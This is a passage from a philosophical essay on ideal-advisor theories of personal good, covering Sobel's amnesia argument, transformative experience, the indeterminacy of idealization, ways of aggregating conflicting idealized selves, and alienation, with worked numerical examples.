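People can often compare experiences from descriptions alone. Someone who has never been shipwrecked can still know that a shipwreck is worse than an ordinary afternoon at home. But a theory that uses the advisor constitutively must also explain what makes one life better than another in hard cases. Sobel's argument therefore requires only that there are some lives nobody can judge from a description.

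### Sobel's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. What is good for a person depends on what an advisor would want for them, given an accurate understanding of every life open to them.
2. Some of those lives can be understood accurately only by living them.
3. Living one life can make a person unable to experience another in the way they otherwise would have.
4. An advisor who lived the lives in turn, remembering each one, would therefore misjudge some of them.
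5. So the advisor must forget each life before starting the next.
6. To compare the lives, the advisor must afterwards remember them all.

Sobel illustrates the third step with first kisses. Suppose a person could have had their first kiss with any of several people, and the advisor needs to know what each would have been like. After the first of these kisses, the advisor has already kissed someone, and so can't experience the others as first kisses. Changing the order only changes which one the advisor experiences as a first kiss.

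The same problem can affect a whole life. Suppose a woman lives contentedly in a remote village and has never heard of any other way to live. An advisor who remembered thirty years in Paris would find the village quiet, or perhaps dull, in a way the woman never did. The advisor would know what it is like to move there from Paris, but not what it is like to live there without knowing of any other life.

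Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is for the advisor to forget each life before living the next. On this amnesia model, the advisor lives in the village, forgets it, and then lives in Paris. All the memories return after the last life ends.

### Forgetting and remembering

Sobel's first objection to the amnesia model is that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. When the memories return, the advisor has a point of view that nobody had during any of the lives. The village woman's contentment may have depended on not knowing about the alternatives, but the advisor now knows about all of them. The advisor may see her contentment as mere ignorance, or may envy it. Either way, the advisor probably cannot judge her life fairly from a point of view so unlike hers.

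*Phenomenal accuracy and vivid memory* (2025), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, suggests a partial answer. It argues that a vivid memory represents a past experience and can be right or wrong about it. If so, a memory doesn't have to reproduce an experience to be accurate. Someone can remember exactly how frightening an examination was without becoming frightened again. So the advisor may still remember a life accurately, even though remembering it is different from living it.

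This answer doesn't defeat Sobel's objection, because the objection concerns the advisor's judgment as well as memory. An advisor could remember perfectly how content the woman was and still be unsure how much that kind of contentment should count against the pleasures of Paris. Living in the village again wouldn't help, because the same problem would return with the memories.

The second objection is that the process might drive the advisor insane. Stipulating that the advisor stays sane, just as the theory already stipulates that the advisor is rational, may not solve the problem. Even if an ideal being needn't share our weaknesses, the advisor is supposed to have authority over a person's good because it is a version of that person, and a mind that could absorb thousands of lifetimes without being disturbed might not resemble the person closely enough. If every sufficiently similar mind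 would break down, requiring sanity leaves the theory with no advisor. This objection is weaker than the one about recall, because it rests on a guess about how people would react to something no one has experienced. The same paper also objects that a person's informed selves at different times may disagree, and that an advisor may think the actual self would be better off dead, but these objections concern the advice rather than what the advisor could know.

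### Comparing fewer lives at once

Sobel later became less sure of his argument. Bramble reports that in a postscript for the 2016 collection, Sobel doubts that subjectivism requires anyone to put so much experience into "a single consciousness". It might be enough to compare possible futures in pairs, without comparing every option with every other.

Comparing lives in pairs greatly reduces what the advisor has to keep in mind, but some pairs will be as difficult as the whole set. For example, the advisor can't experience two possible first kisses as first kisses without forgetting one of them.

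It may also be hard to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Suppose the advisor can't decide between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but clearly prefers X to Z. If a life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one for each tie, X gets 3 points, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1. This ranks Y above Z only because Y did better against X, although the advisor has no preference between Y and Z. The method also needs a result for every pair, and a thousand lives make 499,500 pairs. Bramble doubts that pairwise comparisons could produce even a tolerably detailed ranking. Sobel mentioned the idea in a footnote in 1994, and Bramble can't see what has made it more promising since.

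The postscript's other suggestion is to score each life separately instead of comparing lives. We could measure how good a life is for a person by how far their preferences are satisfied within that one life, as a figure such as 74 percent. Sobel calls theories of this kind "isolatable". No advisor would have to live two lives to apply them.

Bramble replies that a person's preferences about how their own life is going can hardly be well informed if they know little about the other lives they might have led. The village woman's preferences, for example, might be almost entirely satisfied, which would give her a higher score than a Parisian with larger ambitions. If we think she might have preferred Paris had she known about it, we are comparing the two lives again. But we would give up much of the reason for consulting informed desires if we treated that possibility as irrelevant.

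### Rosati's chameleon

In a 1995 paper, Rosati first assumes that an ideal advisor is possible and argues that people might not care about what their advisor cares about. Rosati then argues that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. Norlin explains this second argument by contrasting two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream has the same tastes whichever they eat, and can judge both flavours by those tastes. But someone choosing whether to be sympathetic and attentive to other people or stubbornly obtuse is also deciding whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. An ordinary person must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life.

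It is therefore hard to say what character the advisor should have. A sympathetic advisor would remember the obtuse life with embarrassment, noticing the hurt feelings that the obtuse person missed, while an obtuse advisor would remember the sympathetic life as a lot of fuss about other people. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so completely from one life to the other that, Rosati thinks, no independent personality would be left to prefer either.

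Shemmer gives a shorter version of the argument that Rosati and Sobel share. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. This is impossible because experiencing the event from one of them rules out experiencing it from the other. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against the standard theory, but that one revised version of Railton's view can avoid it.

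Put this way, the argument seems to demand too much. Nobody can taste licorice and peach ice cream separately at the same moment, but people can still prefer one, because they remember the first while tasting the second. Rosati's own version is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on having both experiences at once. People compare ice creams using their settled tastes, but the advisor has no settled character with which to compare the two lives.

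People do sometimes change this much. A man who was callous at twenty and is considerate at fifty may remember quite well what it was like not to notice other people's feelings. This suggests that one person can understand both lives to some extent. But he prefers his present life, and someone who had changed in the opposite direction might prefer a callous one, so neither is the independent judge the theory needs.

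Norlin objects that Rosati never shows that such a judge is impossible, and in the end only insists that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. This seems right, so "incoherent" is too strong. Still, a constitutive theory says that a person's good consists in what the advisor would want, so its defenders should give us some idea of what the advisor would be like, even if nobody has proved the advisor impossible.

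Norlin also objects that the argument does not count against the weaker reading of "full information", on which the advisor knows only as much as the person could. Rosati might accept a theory of that kind, since she refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin thinks the choice between full and limited information is mostly a matter of working out the details.

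The difference matters for choices like Rosati's. Suppose an obtuse man asks what would be good for him, and his advisor knows only what he is capable of knowing. The advisor then understands sympathy only as well as an obtuse man can, and may well tell him not to bother becoming more sympathetic. If the advisor's verdict is only evidence of his good, we can say that the advisor was badly placed to judge and look for better evidence. But if the verdict constitutes his good, then obtuseness really is better for him, just because he can't imagine the alternative. Limiting the information gives us an advisor who could exist, but it weakens Sobel's justification for idealizing, which was that the advisor sees the options as they are.

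### Transformative experiences

Paul gives many more examples of lives that people can't judge in advance, although she writes about how people should make decisions rather than what is good for them. In her best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful but that they can't explain it to a human. Paul argues that you can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one.

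Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it. Eating durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people adore and others find disgusting, is transformative only in this way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your life, and perhaps what it is like to be you. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both ways. Paul argues that having a first child may be too, as may receiving a cochlear implant after a lifetime of deafness spent largely within the Deaf community.

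*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (2022) describes the way of deciding that Paul criticizes. You judge what the new experience would be like and how valuable it would be for you, do the same for continuing your present kind of life, and compare the two. Paul thinks the first step fails because you can't assign a value to an experience you can't imagine. In decision theory, where people should choose the option with the highest expected value, this means that the value of the new experience is undefined.

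It is natural to reply that this is ordinary uncertainty. You may not know what durian tastes like, but you can find out how many people enjoy it. Suppose that pineapple is worth 2 to you, and that durian has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −8. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation would go:

expected value of durian = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

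These figures make it reasonable to order the durian. Paul agrees that people can learn from testimony and could decide based on how people in general respond. She finds this unsatisfying for the biggest decisions, because it leaves out your own view of what your future would be like. She recommends choosing based on whether you want to discover who you would become.

The reply seems good enough for choosing breakfast, and may be for larger decisions too, since nobody ever knows exactly how their life will turn out. But it doesn't help a constitutive ideal-advisor theory, because the advisor was supposed to know whether eating the durian would be good for this diner. Its actual value to the diner is either 10 or −8, and the expected value of 2.8 only helps us decide what it is sensible to order.

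Merely epistemic transformation is not much of a problem for an ideal advisor, who can try the durian. Personal transformation is more troublesome. Paul warns against relying solely on the vampires' testimony because they now have the preferences of vampires. An advisor who has lived as a vampire may come back with those preferences, and then the advisor's enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. An advisor who forgets the vampire life may lose the enthusiasm, but also loses the knowledge of what that life was like.

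### The addict's enthusiasm

In a comment on Sobel's argument, Yudkowsky questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that the correct judgment about a life is the one you would make if you had led it. He says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't consider the overpowering desire it would give him any reason to give him heroin now.

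He suggests that an advisor should instead use the person's current values to judge the possible future experiences. Those values can include caring about whether one's future desires are satisfied. But the advisor wouldn't take on each future self's desires or give them as much weight as they have in that life. For example, the advisor could know how strongly the addict craves heroin without coming to crave it.

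The example shows that living a life can spoil a person's judgment of it, but not that one can understand the life without living it, which is what Sobel denied. Someone who has never been addicted may have only a vague idea of the craving, even if they can judge better than the addict whether it is worth having. In Sobel's amnesia model, the advisor, not the addict, gives the verdict, after all the lives are over and with memories of both the addiction and the lives without it. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest if the craving comes back with the memories, because then the verdict could reflect the drug's effect on the advisor rather than anything good about the life.

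Yudkowsky admits that his suggestion moves Sobel's problem instead of solving it. Someone still has to explain how an advisor could care about a person's future selves in the right way without just adopting their desires. He also has no good account of how an advisor could accurately represent conscious experiences without having them.

A person's current values may not be enough to determine which of his later preferences to trust. A man who has never wanted children may expect to be bored and tired as a father, and then love his daughter so much that he can't imagine wishing for his old life. A heroin addict may also be unable to imagine wishing for his old life. In both cases the experience produced the preference that now supports it, and the earlier self might have refused the experience. Most of us would trust the father's judgment and distrust the addict's. Current values can explain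 the difference if the man already cared about loving someone and wanted to avoid depending on a drug. But if he had cared about neither, the subjectivist would have to find some other difference between the two changes, without just saying that fatherhood is good and addiction is bad.

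## Does idealization give one answer?

Even if an advisor could understand every life open to a person, there might be more than one such advisor. A person could become fully informed in many different ways, and the resulting selves might want different things for the original person. If these ways are equally acceptable, the selves disagree, and nothing decides between them, an ideal-advisor theory leaves that person's good indeterminate.

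A person's informed selves could disagree because they received the facts in different forms or in a different order. They might also disagree because their idealization started from different moments in the person's life or followed different procedures of reflection.

### How the facts are presented

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy depends on bringing the facts vividly to mind. In a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good", the philosopher J. David Velleman objected that a person can represent the same fact in many ways, which may have different effects on what the person wants. If so, there is no single answer to what someone would want with the facts in mind.

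Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation that nine in ten patients survive. She may want it if she keeps picturing the nine who go home, but might refuse it after picturing the one who dies. Both pictures are accurate. Asking for the most vivid picture doesn't help, because a film of the surgery would be more vivid than a table of survival rates but not obviously a better guide to the decision.

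Brandt's procedure does exclude evaluative language, rewards and punishments, artificially induced feelings and reliance on the prestige of whoever supplies the information, so the surgeon can't call the operation brave. But "nine survive" and "one dies" are both statements of fact, so the procedure allows either. A sensible doctor would tell the patient to consider both, and in practice that may be enough. But if the time spent on each description or their order affects what the patient ends up wanting, a theory that uses the advisor constitutively still needs a rule for setting them.

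The objection matters little in cases like the glass of bleach, where no way of describing the facts would change the verdict. It matters more in close decisions, which are the ones people most often want advice about.

### The order in which the person learns them

What a person would want after idealization may depend on the order in which they learn things, whereas in standard probability theory the order of evidence makes no difference to a rational person's final beliefs. In the essay on idealized values, Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, a lover of the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians. With different friends, the same person might have read Seneca years later and found him pompous. Full information ensures that an ideal self eventually reads every book, but their response to each one may still depend on what they experienced before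 it.

The testers in Sobel's ice-cream example can vary the order of the flavours because the taster's palate recovers between spoonfuls. They couldn't do the same with books that change what someone cares about, because making the reader forget a book would also remove what they had understood by reading it. Ten formative experiences can also come in 3,628,800 different orders, which is far too many to try. The order wouldn't matter if nearly all of them led to the same desires, but if they don't, it is hard to see which one would be neutral.

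### Which moment to start from

In his 1994 paper, Sobel raised what Muehlhauser and crazy88 call the "too many voices" objection. People's outlooks change over the years, so idealizing the same person at twenty, forty and seventy may produce three advisors who disagree.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives several examples of people whose values change, although he is asking how they should make decisions rather than what is good for them. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably wouldn't at ninety. Fernando can choose to have his pension scheme give 10 percent of his payments to effective charities once he retires, but he can't reverse the decision. He favours this now, but he expects that in retirement he will want his children to have the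 money.

More information would probably resolve Erik's case. If he fully understood today how little he would enjoy the rides at ninety, he presumably wouldn't want to send himself on them. Fernando's case is harder because he already foresees the disagreement. His present and retired selves may both know everything about the charities and the children and still want different things.

We could choose one moment. Sidgwick asked what a man would *now* desire, which favours the Fernando who is filling in the form. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think privileging any one perspective seems ad hoc. The present is at least less arbitrary than other moments, since it is when Fernando has to decide. But when he retires, that moment will be the present, and the same theory will then imply that the donation is bad for him. So the theory doesn't tell us whether the donation makes his life as a whole go better.

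The claim that fully informed selves of different ages would agree is substantial and needs an argument. If they disagree, we could let the person's preferences break the tie, but as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out, we would then have to decide which preference to use. The remaining option is to combine the selves' views, which requires a way to weigh one self's wishes against another's.

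### Carlsmith's three options

The choice of procedure is the most general source of indeterminacy. Even if we fix the facts, their order and the starting point, the person could reflect alone for a thousand years, argue with copies of themselves or hold a vote among those copies, and these procedures could give different answers. A subjectivist can't just pick the most accurate one. In Enoch's analogy, a watch is accurate if it matches the time, which doesn't depend on the watch, but for a subjectivist the person's good depends on the outcome of the procedure.

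Carlsmith explains the difficulty with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a particular place in its code. We could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and still check that it had the same goal. But we could also find out what it values by reading the code, without idealizing Clippy at all. People have no such place in their minds, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that the procedure is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. We can't require the procedure to leave their values unchanged, because on this theory their values are whatever it produces. Yet brainwashing and blows to the head also change what people want, so the theory needs a reason to exclude them. Carlsmith considers three possible sources for such a reason and finds problems with each.

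One idealization procedure might be right regardless of the person's attitudes. Carlsmith finds full information the most promising candidate. It prevents mistakes about means, and someone who has it needn't put off deciding in case they learn something new. But idealizers usually want the procedure to settle conflicts between a person's ends as well. If Hume was right that facts can't tell us what to want for its own sake, full information won't settle those conflicts. Anything else we might add to the procedure seems to need a value judgment, such as whether the advisor should be calm or passionate, or how much an elegant principle should count against a strong intuition about a particular case. Scientists may prefer simple theories because simple theories are more often true, but a subjectivist can't say the same about simple values. Carlsmith also wonders whether we should force full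 information on the ideal self of someone who has very little interest in the truth.

We could instead use the procedure that the person actually endorses. Someone who trusts their calm judgments more than their angry ones would get a calm advisor. This fits subjectivism well, but people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about what to do. Telling them to follow the procedure they favour is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it. Even if they favour one procedure, it isn't clear why that preference should overrule their others. Carlsmith's Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. We may be glad if the wish prevails, but both attitudes are hers, and the wish doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about another desire.

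This second option also implies that people can't be wrong about which procedure is right for them. But someone who trusts a method of reflection might learn that it would make them give up something they cherish, and reasonably take this as evidence against the method. Other people might endorse a procedure that locks in their beliefs early and leaves them permanently deceived. One could reply that they wouldn't endorse it if they thought about it more.

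That suggests using the procedure that the person *would endorse if idealized*. But this is circular, because we can't identify the idealized person until we have chosen a procedure. We could try to break the circle by adding checks. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. But he could just as well have imagined a hundred copies, or a billion years. Someone who only wanted to make a better decision could stop when more thinking was no longer worth the effort. A constitutive theory doesn't allow stopping for that reason, because it defines the person's good as the result of the procedure, and more thought might have changed that result.

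Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton faces a similar choice. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If his idealized self wants him to go because the actual David already loves music, the verdict depends on his present psychology, and the explanation doesn't cover people who have never heard music but would love it. If the idealized David loves music only because of the idealization, Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David any reason to go. Railton could answer, as with Lonnie's clear liquids, that the festival is good for David because of facts about the actual David, for example that he would enjoy it once he got there.

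### A procedure that approves of itself

Subjectivists might accept the circularity and require only that a procedure be self-approving, meaning that the person who comes out of it would choose to go through it. This test is very easy to pass.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. If her idealization includes reading the novel, she becomes an egoist and is glad it freed her from what she now considers a foolish concern for others. If her idealization leaves it out, she remains an altruist and is glad she avoided it. Each idealized version of her approves of the procedure that produced it, but the two give her opposite advice.

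An idealization procedure can shape the values that people later use to judge it. Brainwashing that made someone care only about paperclips could also make them grateful for the brainwashing. Approval that a procedure itself produces is therefore no evidence that the procedure is a good one.

Some candidates do fail the test. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the novel would disappoint her, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and she will wish she had written it. Neither future self approves of the choice that produced her. So several conflicting selves may pass the test, or none may, and in either case we need some other way to choose.

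### Two selves and four options

Suppose that Ines, a teacher, can stay in her job, retrain, emigrate or quit with no plan. Two equally good idealizations of her produce a settled self and a restless self, who score the options as follows:

| Option | Settled self | Restless self | Sum | Sum if the restless self's scores are tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Retrain | 7 | 6 | 13 | 25 |
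| Emigrate | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Quit | −5 | −5 | −10 | −20 |

Both selves put quitting last, so it comes last whatever positive weights we give them when we combine their scores. They disagree about every pair of the other three options.

If we add the scores, retraining has the highest total, although neither self ranks it first. If we triple the restless self's scores before adding, which changes neither self's preferences, emigrating has the highest total.

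To see why the tripling is legitimate, we need to know what the scores mean. Pettigrew describes the usual way of measuring how strongly someone wants something, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We pick any two numbers for the person's best and worst options, and then find the gamble between those two that the person likes exactly as much as the option we want to measure. For the settled self, retraining is as good as an 80 percent chance of staying and a 20 percent chance of quitting:

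0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

If we had picked 30 and −15 as the endpoints, retraining would have scored 21, and the settled self would still accept the same gambles. The numbers measure how each self compares the options with one another, not whether the restless self's 10 is as strong a preference as the settled self's 10.

Which option wins depends on this missing information. If we multiply the restless self's scores by *k*, the totals are 10 for staying, 7 + 6*k* for retraining and 10*k* for emigrating. Staying wins if *k* is below 0.5, retraining wins if *k* is between 0.5 and 1.75, and emigrating wins if *k* is above 1.75.

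### Putting the selves on one scale

Economists and philosophers have long faced this problem when comparing the welfare of different people, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that it returns when we compare one person's selves. One well-known answer, the zero-one rule, scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Ines's selves then score staying, retraining and emigrating at about (1, 0.80, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.73, 1). Retraining wins with a total of 1.53, against 1.33 for each of the others, and tripling one self's original scores no longer changes the result.

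Pettigrew rejects the rule because of people like Michael, who has a dark imagination. Each time Michael thinks of a more horrible way for life to go, that becomes his new 0 and his scores for everything else go up, including his score for lemon ice cream. The rule can also change Ines's verdict. Suppose her settled self imagines a nightmare that was never going to happen and would score it at −90, while her restless self never thinks of it. The settled self's scores for staying, retraining and emigrating become 1, 0.97 and 0.90. Emigrating now wins with 1.90, against 1.70 for retraining.

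We could instead adjust the scales so that each self's scores have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The two sets of scores in the table are already almost equally spread out, so retraining would win. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, report equalizing variance as the most promising way to put rival moral theories on an equal footing. But they warn that such methods can conflict with principles of rational choice, such as the principle that adding an irrelevant option shouldn't change which of the others is best.

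Pettigrew's own solution relies on a person's ability to compare changes in their desires. Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation, and she knows that police work would make her value conformity more. Once she is an officer, she might judge that her desire for police work has grown by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two suitable judgments of this kind would put her earlier and later desires on one scale. This seems reasonable for Aneri, who can remember how she used to feel. It helps less with Ines, whose settled and restless selves are alternatives rather than stages of one life, so neither has ever been the other. A third self who had been both could perhaps compare them, but Sobel and Rosati doubted that anyone could be such an advisor.

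After fixing the scale, we still have to decide how much each self counts. Pettigrew recommends a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. He argues that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. If three friends score an evening of darts at 6, 9 and 3, a group score of 1 is wrong because 4 is closer to all three scores.

Weights can easily decide a case like Fernando's. Suppose that, on a common scale, the present Fernando scores the charities at 8 and his children at 5, while the retired Fernando scores them at 2 and 9. With equal weights the children win by 7 to 5. If the present Fernando gets three quarters of the weight, the charities win:

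charities: 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5
children: 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 = 6

Pettigrew treats setting the weights as a separate problem, which includes how much the past should count and whether to discount the future. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now cares only about physics. On the same day, a university offers her a place to study physics and some friends ask her to join their band. If her past self has no weight, the choice is easy. Giving that self some weight respects a large part of her life, but could commit her to a career she no longer wants. Averaging is a way to combine the selves' wishes once we have the weights, but it doesn't settle whether Blandine's old ambition should still count.

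### A parliament of selves

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested a different way to combine conflicting views, meant for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. He proposed that they imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. A small group of delegates can still get its way on the issues that matter most under its theory by giving up influence on others. Someone who gives egoism a 90 percent probability and utilitarianism 10 percent might live selfishly but donate part of their income. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted that it was rather underdetermined.

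Muehlhauser and crazy88 apply the parliamentary model to personal CEV, which is coherent extrapolated volition for a single individual. They would extrapolate the person from various starting times and along different paths, then appoint some of the resulting selves to a parliament. The model avoids the "too many voices" objection because the selves don't have to agree, and it avoids Sobel's objections to amnesia because no self has to live through every life and forget each one.

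In Bostrom's version, the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes wins. Suppose Ines's two selves each have half the seats. Without a deal, the settled delegates vote to stay, the restless ones vote to emigrate, and each side expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Retraining would give the settled self 7 and the restless self 6, so both gain by agreeing to it. Tripling the restless self's scores gives her 15 without the deal and 18 with it, so she still prefers the deal. The two selves' scores don't need to be on a common scale, because each self compares only her own prospects.

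The distribution of seats matters a great deal, however. If the restless self has 70 percent of them, her delegates expect 7 from holding out for emigration and would get only 6 from retraining, so they will refuse to retrain. Bostrom can distribute seats by probability because one of the moral theories may be true. If an ideal self is only evidence of Ines's good, we can likewise ask how likely each self is to be right. On a constitutive theory, the parliament's vote determines her good, so the selves have nothing to be right about beforehand, and the theory needs some other basis for allocating seats. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that the parliament may not be an adequate account of what value is, and defend it as a way of finding out what someone values. They also warn that choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive them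 insane.

The result also depends on the rules for reaching a decision. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a rule that makes an option's actual chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, which protects minorities. But they describe the parliament as a family of methods, since every voting system has some theoretical defect and experts disagree about which is best. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option with the largest product of gains over a "disagreement point", which is what each side gets if they don't reach an agreement. If the sides have unequal weights, each gain is raised to the power of that side's weight.

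Suppose that Ines's selves would each get 0 if they disagreed, which is their lowest score once quitting is excluded. With equal weights, the products are 10 × 0 = 0 for staying, 7 × 6 = 42 for retraining and 0 × 10 = 0 for emigrating. Retraining wins, and tripling one self's scores triples every product without changing the order. But a metaphorical negotiation has no real disagreement point, so someone has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention doing nothing as one natural choice. If doing nothing means that Ines keeps her job, the settled self already has her 10 and will reject every change, so Ines stays. The formula removes the need for a common scale, but the choice of disagreement point can decide the result just as arbitrarily. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior overall to at least one version of maximizing expected value.

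### Betting on agreement

None of this would matter much if the different idealizations agreed in the end, and Carlsmith allows that they might. Perhaps the order in which people read, travel and argue makes little difference, provided they avoid obvious mistakes and continue for long enough. Nobody can test full idealization, though experiments on reflection offer some evidence about how far ordinary people's views shift. The examples of Fernando and the egoist novel give some reason to doubt that agreement is inevitable, but they don't show that it is rare.

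Some people might bet on convergence even if they thought it unlikely. They would reason that if reflection leads to one answer, they would miss it by clinging to their present views, and if it doesn't, no answer is better than another, so they lose nothing by reflecting. Lukas Gloor, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, objects that this works only for people whose values are still unformed. Suppose a man is certain he wants to look after his elderly father, and reflection would lead him to different conclusions depending on how he went about it. If he ends up caring more about his career, he has lost something, because the possible outcomes aren't equally good by the standards he has now.

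Gloor thinks that how much reflection matters to someone depends on how likely they think it is to change their mind. They can also choose a cautious procedure, which fills in what they are unsure about and protects the convictions they don't want to risk. Carlsmith replied that confidence does seem to favour this kind of caution, but that people who are very unsure of their values might reasonably be cautious too. Gloor's point is about what it makes sense to risk. It doesn't show that firm convictions are correct, since an egoist and an altruist could both use it to justify avoiding anything that might change their values.

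### Living with more than one answer

A theory can also allow some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Perhaps a person's good is vague in the same way, and a theory that ranked every possible life exactly would be too precise. On this view, if some of Ines's informed selves favour staying and others favour emigrating, neither option is better for her.

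This doesn't make them equally good. Suppose a pay rise makes staying slightly better according to both selves, so that its scores go from (10, 0) to (11, 1). If staying and emigrating had been equally good, staying would now be better. But the restless self still much prefers to emigrate, so the disagreement remains. The two options are incomparable, at least as far as these selves can settle it.

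We can still accept whatever all the selves agree on. Ines shouldn't quit without a plan, and we can tell her so without comparing scales, choosing weights or holding a vote. Carlsmith similarly doubts that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they disagree about much else. This reply seems right, and it still gives an answer in many of the cases that first led people to idealize desires, including the glass of bleach.

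The weakness of relying on consensus is that the selves agree on less as we admit more of them. One eccentric idealized self that loved the idea of quitting would remove our only firm advice to Ines. We could exclude that self if we had a reason to reject the procedure that produced it, but Carlsmith's three options were attempts to find such a reason. We could instead follow the great majority of selves, as Carlsmith suggests, but then we have to decide how to count them. Majority preferences can also be circular. If one self ranks the options stay, retrain, emigrate, another ranks them retrain, emigrate, stay, and a third ranks them emigrate, stay, retrain, then two out of three prefer staying to retraining, retraining to emigrating, and emigrating to staying.

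Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that indeterminacy is a bigger problem for a constitutive theory than for someone using ideal selves to find out roughly what a person values, because a constitutive theory has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. This requirement may be too strict, since the truth about a person's good could itself be vague. But defenders of a constitutive theory who give this reply would have to accept that there is often no fact about which of two very different lives would be better for someone, even when the choice matters enormously to that person.

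Carlsmith concludes that subjectivists should stop expecting their ideal selves to make such choices for them. He compares the view he prefers to existentialism, because it holds that people partly create their values by choosing and don't just discover what another version of themselves would have wanted. Ines can listen to both selves, rule out quitting and then decide to emigrate. On Carlsmith's view, she needn't have been destined to value a life abroad, and committing to one may be part of how she comes to value it.

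## Is the ideal self's verdict still the person's own good?

Suppose that all of Ines's informed selves agreed that she should emigrate. Her good would no longer be indeterminate, but she could still ask why their agreement should matter to her. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who says that someone who learns that an ideal observer values things differently may reply "So what?" without showing contempt for reason or value. The problem of alienation is that if an ideal self wants things that the actual self doesn't care about and could never come to care about, its verdict seems to describe somebody else's good.

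### A good must engage the person

The critics who raise this problem got their premise from Railton. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* starts from a much-quoted passage of *Facts and Values*, where Railton writes that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have a connection with what they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. He adds that an account of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it might fail to engage them in any such way.

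Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and religion are good for many people, but it would be perverse to insist that they are good for her. An objective-list theorist who thinks that family life benefits everyone has to explain why Ann is an exception. Railton doesn't have to, because on his theory nothing is good for Ann unless an informed version of her would want it for her.

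The requirement also matters to Railton's larger argument. He lists internalism, roughly the idea that values must be able to move people, among the three main philosophical arguments for separating facts from values. Plain facts can fail to move a person, so it seems they can't be values. But it is a plain fact about Lonnie that he would want clear liquids if he understood his condition, and this fact is connected to what moves him. Railton can therefore accept the requirement and still treat a person's good as a matter of fact.

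The qualification about being rational and aware matters because, without it, clear liquids couldn't be good for Lonnie, who finds them distasteful. But a short lesson about dehydration would be enough to make Lonnie want them. The more a person has to change before an option attracts them, the weaker that attraction is as evidence about the person as they were before the change.

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of connection the requirement demands. On Dorsey's version, the Resonance Constraint, something is good for a person only if that person takes the right sort of valuing attitude towards it. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong. Someone could spend their life happily eating, dancing and reading without ever valuing enjoyment, and the constraint seems to imply that this enjoyment does them no more good than staring at a wall. Infants and cats also can't value anything in the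 demanding sense, yet being happy is surely good for them.

Fanciullo instead proposes an Engagement Constraint, under which something is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling on their part. Motivation alone isn't enough. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that is off, but who finds nothing appealing in the music or anything else about doing so. Turning on radios does this man no good. Similarly, Ann is motivated to attend her pointless meetings, since she goes to them, but nothing about them attracts her.

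On Fanciullo's version, the feeling has to occur in the life of the person whose good it is. Railton's definition doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't restrict what the advisor may want. An advisor who finds string quartets magnificent might want the actual self to hear them even if the actual self will never feel anything for music.

### Rosati's argument and the two-level test

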